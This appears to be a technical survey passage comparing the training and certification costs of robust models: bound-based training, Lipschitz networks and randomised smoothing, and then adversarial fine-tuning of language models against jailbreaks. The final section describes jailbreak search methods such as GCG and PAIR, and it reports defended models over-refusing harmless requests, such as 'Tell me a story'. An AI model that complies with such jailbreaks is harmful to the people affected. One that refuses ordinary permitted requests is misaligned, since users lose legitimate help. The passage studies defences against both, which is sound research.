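|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 245 | 371 | 1,708 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| L, MNIST | 364 | 954 | 35,518 | 2.6 | 98 |
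| O, MNIST | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 | 3.5 | 156 |
| B, CIFAR-10 | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| M, CIFAR-10 | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 | 2.9 | 36 |
| DM-large, CIFAR-10, four GPUs | 40,496 | 91,288 | not run | 2.3 | – |

Network O has roughly a hundred times as many hidden units as network A. Training O took about 4 times as long as training A with IBP, 10 times as long with CROWN-IBP and 94 times as long with COAP, which took nearly 45 hours. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also had to reduce COAP's batch size where it ran out of memory. On another small MNIST network, COAP needed four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP and took eight times as long.

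Network O, trained for 100 epochs in batches of 256 images, processed about 23 batches per second with IBP and 6.4 with CROWN-IBP. Network M, trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, processed about 56 batches per second with IBP and 19 with CROWN-IBP.

These timings don't include standard training, so they don't give slowdowns directly. If IBP's slowdown of 2.3 in Gowal and colleagues' test applies here, the slowdown would be between 3.5 and 8 for CROWN-IBP and about 360 for COAP on network O. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that linear relaxation methods can slow training "by a factor of hundreds". That seems right for their largest COAP run, but the slowdown for COAP on network B would be only about 7.5.

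CROWN-IBP's throughput also changes during the run, which the average doesn't show. The program uses the slower bound while it gradually increases the budget, and usually switches to plain IBP afterwards. On the MNIST networks, this increase lasts 60 of the 100 epochs. If the other epochs on network O take as long as IBP epochs, the extra 2,617 seconds all fall in those 60 epochs, which then take about 54 seconds each instead of 10. Throughput would be 4.4 batches per second during the increase and 23 afterwards. Someone who timed only the end of the run would conclude that CROWN-IBP takes no longer than IBP.

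### Loss fusion

Loss fusion removes the dependence on the number of classes. Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of a single sum over classes,

$$S = 1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-m_i}.$$

CROWN-IBP originally bounded each margin $m_i$ separately and then put the bounds into this formula. Loss fusion treats $S$ as another output of the network and bounds it directly, which takes one backward calculation to the pixels instead of one for each margin (199 on Tiny ImageNet).

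Loss fusion reduces the computation per update, but training may then need more updates. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion tended to need more epochs and sometimes did worse than plain IBP in a short run. Training without loss fusion took much more computation.

### Warm-up and the gradual growth of the budget

Most certified training runs start below the full budget, because in an untrained network the IBP limits are so wide that the loss bound gives little useful direction. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up of standard training, then slowly increase the budget from zero while giving the certified loss more weight. Without the gradual increase, none of their MNIST networks learned anything at a budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. Some papers instead use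 "warm-up" for the period in which the budget grows.

| Schedule | Epochs | Images per batch | Warm-up | Growth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 2,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 5,000 updates | 50,000 updates |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, main results | 3,200 | 1,024 | 320 epochs | 1,600 epochs |

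Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. Their schedule processes 160 million images, while a standard run of 200 epochs with 128 images per batch processes 10 million. Most of the difference comes from the batch size, which is 12.5 times as large. The number of updates is only somewhat higher, at 100,000 instead of 78,200.

If IBP takes 2.3 times as long per image as standard training, this schedule takes as long as 37 standard runs of 200 epochs. Seven-step PGD training for 200 epochs, at a slowdown of 5.7, takes as long as 5.7 of those runs. IBP is 2.4 times faster per update at equal batch size, but its whole run takes about six and a half times as long. Gowal and colleagues gave their own PGD baseline the same learning-rate schedule as IBP, so IBP takes longer overall only when compared with PGD training of the more usual length.

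Part of the long schedule improves verified error only modestly. With 350 epochs and batches of 50 images, Gowal and colleagues reached a verified error of 71.70% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, compared with 67.96% for the full run, which processed about nine times as many images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 240 epochs gave a verified error within 1% of the one they obtained with 2,200.

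The figure of 2.3 may also understate the time per update in the full CIFAR-10 run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who contacted the IBP researchers, report that the 68.44% result required an additional PGD training loss. Without it, IBP's verified error was 73.52%. A PGD loss adds attack steps to every update that uses it, and the small-network timings for IBP don't include those steps.

Shi and colleagues tried to shorten the training schedule. They scaled the initial weights so that the bounds didn't widen rapidly from layer to layer, added a penalty to control how many ReLUs were active, and normalised the values before each ReLU. With these changes, IBP reached lower standard and verified errors than ordinary IBP and CROWN-IBP on equally short schedules.

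### Combining attacks with bounds

IBP's bound on the worst loss is often too high and PGD's estimate is too low, so several newer methods aim for a value in between. The resulting training loss is no longer a proven upper bound, but a separate verifier can still certify the trained network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the main methods in one code base and tuned them all in the same way.

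SABR first runs a PGD attack on the image. It then applies IBP to a small box around the adversarial example instead of to the whole budget. In the units used above, the attack takes $2K$ and the IBP update 6, so

$$\text{slowdown}_{\text{SABR}} \approx \frac{2K+6}{3} = 2+\tfrac{2}{3}K.$$

MTL-IBP computes both a PGD loss and an IBP loss over the full budget, and minimises a weighted average of the two:

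$$L = (1-\tau)L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau L_{\text{IBP}}$$

MTL-IBP needs another 3 units for the pass on the adversarial example, which gives a slowdown of about $3+\tfrac{2}{3}K$. With ten attack steps, these operation counts predict slowdowns of 8.7 for SABR and 9.7 for MTL-IBP. With one step, the predicted slowdowns fall to 2.7 for SABR and 3.7 for MTL-IBP.

A single attack step often works in certified training, though it can fail badly in ordinary adversarial training. Mao and colleagues explain this by counting the ReLUs that switch on or off as the input varies within the perturbation budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many of these ReLUs as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial training method. Fewer switches make the loss smoother, so a weak attack gets closer to the maximum loss within the budget.

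TAPS splits the network in two, with IBP for the earlier layers and PGD for the later ones. This limits the build-up of slack, since IBP's error grows exponentially with depth. However, TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, so its computation again grows with the number of classes, although each attack step passes through only the later layers. If these layers account for a fifth of the network's computation and there are nine other classes, ten attack steps per class take as much computation as $9\times10\times0.2=18$ steps through the whole network, or 12 standard updates. STAPS, which combines TAPS and SABR, also has to find the small box first.

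### Certified accuracy and its price

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with every method. With standard training it had an accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, budget 2 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | Tiny ImageNet, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% / about 0 | 78.71% / about 0 | 46.78% / about 0 |
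| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

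The zeros for PGD are uncertain estimates. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten, but a network with a true certified accuracy of 20% would also produce ten failures about one time in nine. A failure due to the time limit also doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Under strong attacks, the PGD network still classified 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 2. Certified training produces networks that a verifier can prove robust, and this also saves computing time after training.

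The loss of standard accuracy depends strongly on the budget. At a budget of 2 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP loses 12 points compared with standard training and certifies 64% of the test images. At a budget of 8, it loses 37 points and certifies 35%. Its accuracy under attack at the larger budget is 36.02%, practically the same as the PGD network's 35.93%, but the PGD network is 24 points more accurate on unaltered images. EDAC reaches 42.48% under attack. The extra loss of standard accuracy therefore brings a proof for about a third of the images, but no better resistance to known attacks. The loss is much smaller on MNIST, where TAPS certified 93.95% of images at a budget of 0.3 with a standard accuracy of 98.56%, compared with 99.50% for standard training.

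Computing attacks as well as bounds is worth the extra time mainly at small perturbation budgets. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 7.9 points higher than IBP's on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it is 8.4 points higher at a budget of 2 but only 0.13 points higher at a budget of 8. CROWN-IBP does worse than IBP at a budget of 8, even though its bound takes more computation. In the original CROWN-IBP experiments, CROWN-IBP did better, with a certified accuracy of 33.06% compared with 29.19% for IBP. IBP has since improved through better initialisation and tuning, which add little to the time per update.

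Tuning adds to the total training time because each setting requires another training run. Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at a budget of 2 from the published 52.85% to 55.99% with better settings and corrected code. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which searches for settings that do well on several measures at once.

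Certified training remains difficult for larger networks and images. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) attributes this to the time and memory that interval and linear bounds require. The measured times support that explanation for COAP, but much less for IBP, which needs only two extra forward passes. Loose bounds and lost accuracy seem to be greater obstacles for IBP. On ImageNet images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' IBP network was certifiably robust on 6.13% of the test images at a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its standard accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same network after standard training.

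## Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Bound-based training computes limits for every image in every batch, while Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, two other certified defences, add their extra computation elsewhere. A Lipschitz network is built to limit how far a change in its input can move its output, and maintaining that limit slows each update. Randomised smoothing adds almost no computation to training, but certifying a single image afterwards takes about 100,000 predictions.

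### A certificate from one forward pass

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For a linear layer, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector, known as the spectral norm. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

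In a 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the vector of class scores by at most $\epsilon$. The margin between two classes shrinks most when one score falls and the other rises by $\epsilon/\sqrt2$ each, so it can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. If the correct class scores 1.5 and the next best 1.2, no perturbation shorter than $0.3/\sqrt2\approx0.21$ can change the prediction. Calculating this bound requires only the ordinary class scores.

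The budget here limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the attacker's change to the image. The usual radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 81 values by 4 each. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 each, so certified accuracies under the two budgets aren't comparable.

The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, but for an ordinary network the bound is usually far too loose to give a useful certificate. It is much tighter when the weight matrices are orthogonal, because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. Most designs therefore keep the weights orthogonal or close to it, which an ordinary gradient step would not do.

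### Operations that slow each update

Most Lipschitz methods train unconstrained parameters and, before each forward pass, convert them into weights that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. The backward pass usually has to go through the conversion too. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods for convolutional layers, which differ mainly in how they convert the parameters.

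BCOP orthogonalises matrices by repeating

$$A \leftarrow A\big(I+\tfrac12(I-A^\top A)\big),$$

often three times per update, and builds the convolution from the results. Cayley and LOT use a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution on an $s\times s$ image into roughly $s^2$ separate small matrices. Cayley then inverts matrices to make each one orthogonal, and LOT runs ten rounds of an iterative method.

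CPL divides by the spectral norm of the weights, which it estimates by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and their transpose. The weights change little between updates, so CPL can start from the previous vector and do a single round. CPL also applies two convolutions per layer, while SOC applies five during training. AOL avoids iteration by rescaling the weights with an upper bound on their spectral norm, and SLL combines this bound with CPL's layer design.

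Converting the weights takes the same time for a batch of 16 images as for one of 256. By Prach and colleagues' formulas, an ordinary convolution with 512 channels on a 4 by 4 grid takes about 10 billion multiplications for 256 images. LOT's conversion adds another 86 billion, while Cayley's adds 2 billion. Doubling the batch size would halve the conversion's multiplications per image, so the slowdown of such a method depends strongly on the batch size. After training, the program can convert the weights once and store them. AOL and BCOP then classify as fast as an ordinary network.

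### Seven methods with equal training time

Prach and colleagues gave each method 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, because training every method for the same number of epochs would have given the slow ones far more GPU time. They timed 100 batches, including the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, to calculate how many epochs would fit in the time allowed. They used the same basic architecture throughout, in four sizes from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters.

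*Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) lists the number of epochs that fit into 2 hours. The table gives the results for the medium networks, with about 25 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The throughput assumes 196 batches of 256 images per epoch:

| Method | Epochs in 2 hours | Batches per second | Certified accuracy after 2 hours | Certified accuracy after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
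| CPL | 522 | 14.2 | 61.6% | 65.1% |
| AOL | 367 | 10.0 | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| SLL | 353 | 9.6 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| SOC | 201 | 5.5 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| BCOP | 94 | 2.6 | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Cayley | 70 | 1.9 | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| LOT | 11 | 0.3 | 45.7% | 58.7% |

Prach and colleagues plot the time for standard convolutions without giving exact values, but they describe SOC as about three times slower. If that holds at this size, standard training would process about 16 batches per second. The slowdown would then be roughly 1.2 for CPL, 1.6 for AOL, 6 for BCOP, 9 for Cayley and 55 for LOT. Cayley is much slower than expected from its operation count, probably because GPUs are inefficient at inverting many small matrices.

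The fastest method did best after 2 hours of training, but SOC overtook it by 24 hours despite completing fewer than half as many epochs. AOL, which is almost twice as fast as SOC, stayed about 5 points behind. LOT is competitive when the network is small enough. With about 6 million parameters, it reached 64.6% after 24 hours, compared with 64.2% for CPL.

The time budget matters even more on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. After 2 hours, the medium BCOP network had a certified accuracy of 15.6%, the lowest of the six methods tested at that size. After 24 hours it reached 80.1%, second only to CPL's 82.4%.

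These budgets cover only the final training run. For each CIFAR-10 setting, Prach and colleagues first ran 16 two-hour trials, 32 hours in total, to choose the learning rate and weight decay. They used the same values for the longer runs, which may favour methods whose best settings don't change with the length of training.

Memory also limits the size of some networks. LOT stores about $40s^2c^2$ intermediate numbers for each layer with $c$ channels. In the largest network, this takes 2.7 GB per layer, or about 67 GB for the 25 main convolutions. Together with everything else that training stores, this exceeded the GPU's 80 GB. A smaller batch would not have helped much, because the memory needed to convert the weights doesn't depend on the number of images.

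### Scaling Lipschitz networks to ImageNet

The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers ten years of these designs. Two of the latest scale to full ImageNet. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), still uses Fourier transforms. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes both the Fourier transforms and the conversion of the weights.

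LipNeXt's optimiser keeps an orthogonal matrix $X$ orthogonal by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix:

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^\top=-\Delta.$$

The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation. But large networks train with small learning rates, so $\Delta$ is usually small and $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$ approximates the exponential well. The whole procedure adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors build up, so the program restores exact orthogonality at the end of every epoch.

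LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position in each direction, which requires no arithmetic. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length for every image when the edges wrap around.

They timed training on a machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
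|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time per epoch, partly because it trains with 16-bit numbers. BRONet can't make full use of low-precision hardware because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers. LiResNet, which relies on power iteration, sometimes overflowed in 16-bit format and had to use 32 bits.

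Training BRONet on artificially generated images as well raises its certified accuracy to 40.7%, which makes the gain smaller. Hu and colleagues give no time for standard training of a comparable network, so the slowdown is unknown. Training the larger LipNeXt for 100 epochs would take about 30 hours on the eight GPUs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no constraint on the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier $g$ that returns whichever class the network $f$ predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

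$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If the network predicts the top class with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and 99% gives 0.58. The proof works for any network, because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly and can't change the vote by much.

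An ordinary network does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues add fresh noise of the same strength to the training images. The noise requires one random number per pixel value, and no attack has to be computed. An update still takes one gradient pass, so the predicted slowdown is barely above 1.

The slow part comes after training, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network and the program has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On an RTX 2080 Ti GPU, this took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer ResNet and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50.

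Large radii need many samples even when every noisy copy gets the same label. In that best case, $n$ samples and an error rate of $\alpha$ give

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

At $\alpha=0.001$, the radius can't exceed $1.5\sigma$ with 100 samples, $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000 or $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

At 15 seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 42 hours. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. A prediction without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 samples, but it still requires 100 forward passes instead of one. With 100 samples, the classifier also gave no prediction for 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 samples.

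Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at large radii than current Lipschitz networks. At a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and each needs only one forward pass. Smoothing's certificates are probabilistic, and Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security is critical.

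### SmoothAdv and MACER

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combine smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. Each attack step follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{x'}\Big(-\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\eta_i)\Big),$$

where $F_y$ is the network's probability for the correct class and $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ are noise samples. After the attack, the program adds the same noise samples to the perturbed image and trains on all $m$ copies.

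One attack step therefore takes $m$ gradient passes. With $K$ steps and the final update, the total is

$$mK+m=m(K+1).$$

With ten steps, a batch takes 11 gradient passes at $m=1$ and 88 at $m=8$, the largest number of noise samples that Salman and colleagues used in training. If the code skips the parameter gradients during the attack, the work falls to the equivalent of about 7.7 and 61 passes. The $m$ noisy copies can run in parallel, unlike the attack steps, so a batch would take less time on a GPU with spare capacity than these counts imply.

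On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best SmoothAdv network had a certified accuracy of 58%, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet the figures were 56% and 49%. Both methods use the same certification procedure.

*MACER* (2020) trains the network to increase its certified radius directly, without an attack. On CIFAR-10 an epoch took 504 seconds, and the full run of 440 epochs took 61.6 hours. *MACER* claims performance comparable with SmoothAdv at four times the speed, but for a shorter run of 150 epochs, or 21 hours. If the claim compares total times, SmoothAdv took about 84 hours, and the full MACER run was only 1.4 times as fast.

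### Training and certification together

Suppose someone trains a network with $U$ updates of $t$ seconds each and then certifies $N$ inputs at $q$ seconds per input. The total time is

$$T=Ut+Nq.$$

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timing corresponds to about 6,700 forward passes per second. If a gradient pass takes as long as three forward passes, an update on 128 images takes 58 milliseconds. A run of 200 epochs, or 78,200 updates, then takes 1.25 hours, the same time as certifying 300 images.

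Now compare smoothing with two Lipschitz networks that need the same number of updates and have slowdowns of 3 and 9, about the values estimated for SOC and Cayley. Certifying 10,000 images with either of them takes seconds, which the table ignores:

| | Smoothing with Gaussian noise | Lipschitz, slowdown 3 | Lipschitz, slowdown 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training throughput (batches per second) | 17.4 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
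| Training time | 1.25 hours | 3.75 hours | 11.25 hours |
| Total with 500 certified images | 3.3 hours | 3.75 hours | 11.25 hours |
| Total with 10,000 certified images | 42.9 hours | 3.75 hours | 11.25 hours |

Smoothing has the highest training throughput, but with 10,000 certified images it has by far the highest total time for training and certification. Its total exceeds that of the faster Lipschitz network after 600 images and that of the slower one after 2,400. Even if a Lipschitz network trained for 24 hours, smoothing would have the higher total after about 5,500 images. The difference keeps growing in a deployed system that has to certify every input. Some bound-trained networks need a slow verifier, which adds to their totals in the same way.

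Training speed alone can also make a method look worse than it is. By the simple count, SmoothAdv with ten steps and eight noise samples has a slowdown of 88, so the same run would take 110 hours instead of 1.25. When certification is included, SmoothAdv takes 3.5 times as much computing time as Gaussian-noise training for 10,000 certified images, but only 1.3 times as much for 100,000, and it achieves higher certified accuracy.

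## Adversarial training of language models

An image attack can change every pixel slightly, using one gradient to find the direction for all of them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attack can't change a token slightly. To find a harmful prompt, a program has to search among discrete choices, and each candidate requires another forward pass.

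Most of the defences below are a kind of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. They mainly protect against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

### Training against searched prompts

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a test set of harmful requests and a defence called R2D2. R2D2 trains against GCG, a widely used automatic search that took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 513 forward passes and one backward pass for each search step. A full search of 500 steps, the length used for testing in *MixAT* (2025), therefore takes about 257,000 passes, compared with 20 for ten-step PGD on an image.

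R2D2 avoids most of this computation by keeping a pool of 180 prompts, much as Free training carries its perturbation from one batch to the next. For each update, it draws eight prompts from the pool, continues the search on them for five steps and trains the model to refuse them. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. *HarmBench* ran 500 updates in 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts per update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

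R2D2 can be compared with ordinary fine-tuning using Xhonneux and colleagues' formulas, which assume a batch of 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful prompts. Each harmful prompt enters the loss twice, once to make the refusal more likely and once to make the harmful answer less likely. With the attack, an update takes 82,816 forward and backward passes, about 144 times the 576 needed without it. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the update takes about 96 times as long.

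### Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. PGD can change these numbers as if they were pixels. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, but the attack needs only ten steps, each with one gradient pass.

They propose two methods. CAT mixes seven ordinary examples with every harmful one. CAPO trains only on harmful prompts and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If a share $h$ of the batch is harmful and every harmful prompt enters the loss twice, the update takes $1+h$ gradient passes and the attack takes $Kh$, so

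$$\text{slowdown} = 1+\frac{Kh}{1+h}.$$

With $K=10$, this gives a predicted slowdown of 2.1 for CAT, where $h=\tfrac18$, and 6 for CAPO, where $h=1$. The predicted slowdown for ten-step PGD training on images is 11. CAT's slowdown is much lower mainly because it does not perturb most of the batch.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) attacks four layers at once, along with the embeddings. The paper compares compute with plain refusal training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests without any attack. It reports 9 times that compute for LAT and 6,558 times for R2D2.

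The factor of 6,558 is far more than 144 because their figures compare whole runs. If they used Xhonneux and colleagues' total of 166 million passes for R2D2, their refusal training took about 25,000 passes. R2D2 without its attack would have taken 1.15 million, or 46 times as many. The 6,558 would then be the product of 144 for the attack and 46 for a longer run with larger batches.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used LAT to train language models as text classifiers. Eight attack steps accounted for about two thirds of the computation in each update, so the attack roughly tripled the computation per update. The loss covers both the clean and the perturbed text, so the whole update takes roughly six gradient passes.

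| Method | Attack steps per update | Gradient passes per update | Slowdown from the attack | GPU-hours for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5 | 108 | 96 | 128 (A100) |
| CAT | 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 13.3 (A100) |
| CAPO | 10 | 12 | 6 | – |
| LAT | 8 | about 6 | about 3 | 1.7 (H200) |

R2D2 uses many forward passes, and its row counts three of them as one gradient pass. The LAT row combines classifiers from He and colleagues with a training time from *MixAT*. The CAT time also comes from *MixAT*.

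### Pass counts and GPU-hours

Xhonneux and colleagues count 708 times as many passes in a whole R2D2 run as in CAT, and 299 times as many as in CAPO. They quote the 299-fold figure as the saving. R2D2 uses only 9.6 times as many GPU-hours as CAT.

Some of this gap may come from the count, which is based on 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, while *HarmBench* reports 500 updates with eight. With the *HarmBench* figures, the attacks take 10 million passes instead of 164 million, and R2D2 needs only about 44 times as many passes as CAT. The GPU time matches neither total well. If a full search takes 500 steps in 20 minutes, an A100 runs about 214 passes per second, so 128 GPU-hours would allow roughly 99 million passes.

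The timings for CAT disagree even more. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update on one A100, or 42 minutes for a run of 780 updates. In *MixAT*, 760 updates on a similar model took 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s, or 63 GPU-seconds per update. Differences in sequence length or code might explain part of this 20-fold gap, but the full gap is hard to account for.

The cleanest measured slowdown comes from the MixAT method. It paraphrases harmful requests to make them more persuasive and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrased text. The same experiments include a baseline that trains on the paraphrases without perturbing them, with the same GPUs and the same 300 updates:

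| Model | Paraphrases only | MixAT | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 h 50 min | 4 h 00 min | 1.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 h 40 min | 4 h 50 min | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 00 min | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 h 00 min | 5 h 15 min | 1.75 |

These are all below the 2.1 that the formula gives for CAT's mix of data. Work that doesn't depend on the attack, such as loading data, may make up a good part of each update.

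Adding prompts found by search lengthens training further. When 10% of the training prompts came from a GCG search of only 100 steps, training Zephyr-7B on an H200 GPU took 16 hours instead of 2 hours 5 minutes, 7.7 times as long. The text of *MixAT* gives the increase as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and its table supports the higher figure.

### Robustness to discrete attacks and loss of usefulness

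The *MixAT* tests used 40 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. A separate set of 250 harmless requests measured how often the models refused without reason. For Zephyr-7B the results were:

| Training | GPU-hours | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
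| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, two versions | 1.7 (H200) | 20.0% / 45.0% | 52.5% / 97.5% | 38.4% / 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 (A100) | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 8.0 (A100) | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 16.0 (H200) | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT trains on perturbations that take little compute to produce, and this protects the model fairly well against GCG, even though it never saw a searched prompt in training. The protection is weaker against paraphrased requests, and at least one attack still worked on about two thirds of the requests. R2D2 did no better overall, despite its much longer training. It stopped GCG completely but failed against attacks that it hadn't trained on.

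Every method that cuts GCG's success rate to 20% or less also makes the model much less useful. R2D2 answered only a third of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused even "Tell me a story", probably because the harmful training prompts used the same commanding style. Usefulness also falls in larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT cut the success rate of the combined attacks from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

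The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the test. On Llama3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, while the model still complied with 99.8% of the benign requests in their own test. In *MixAT*, the released LAT version of the same model answered 63.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 98.0% for the original model.

Robustness scores are no more stable across papers. In Xhonneux and colleagues' table, PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded 60% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reported the opposite order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both tests used 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the reversal, and the attacks must have been set up differently.

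Some direct evidence suggests that robustness carries over from embeddings to text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. Fine-tuning without any attack brought no real gain in robustness, so the attack steps seem necessary, but one step may be enough. On Gemma-2B, one-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, and ten-step CAPO lowered it by 52.5. Using one step instead of ten would reduce the slowdown from 6 to 1.5 by the formula above. However, they tested the one-step version only against GCG, and the model's general ability dropped slightly more than with ten steps.

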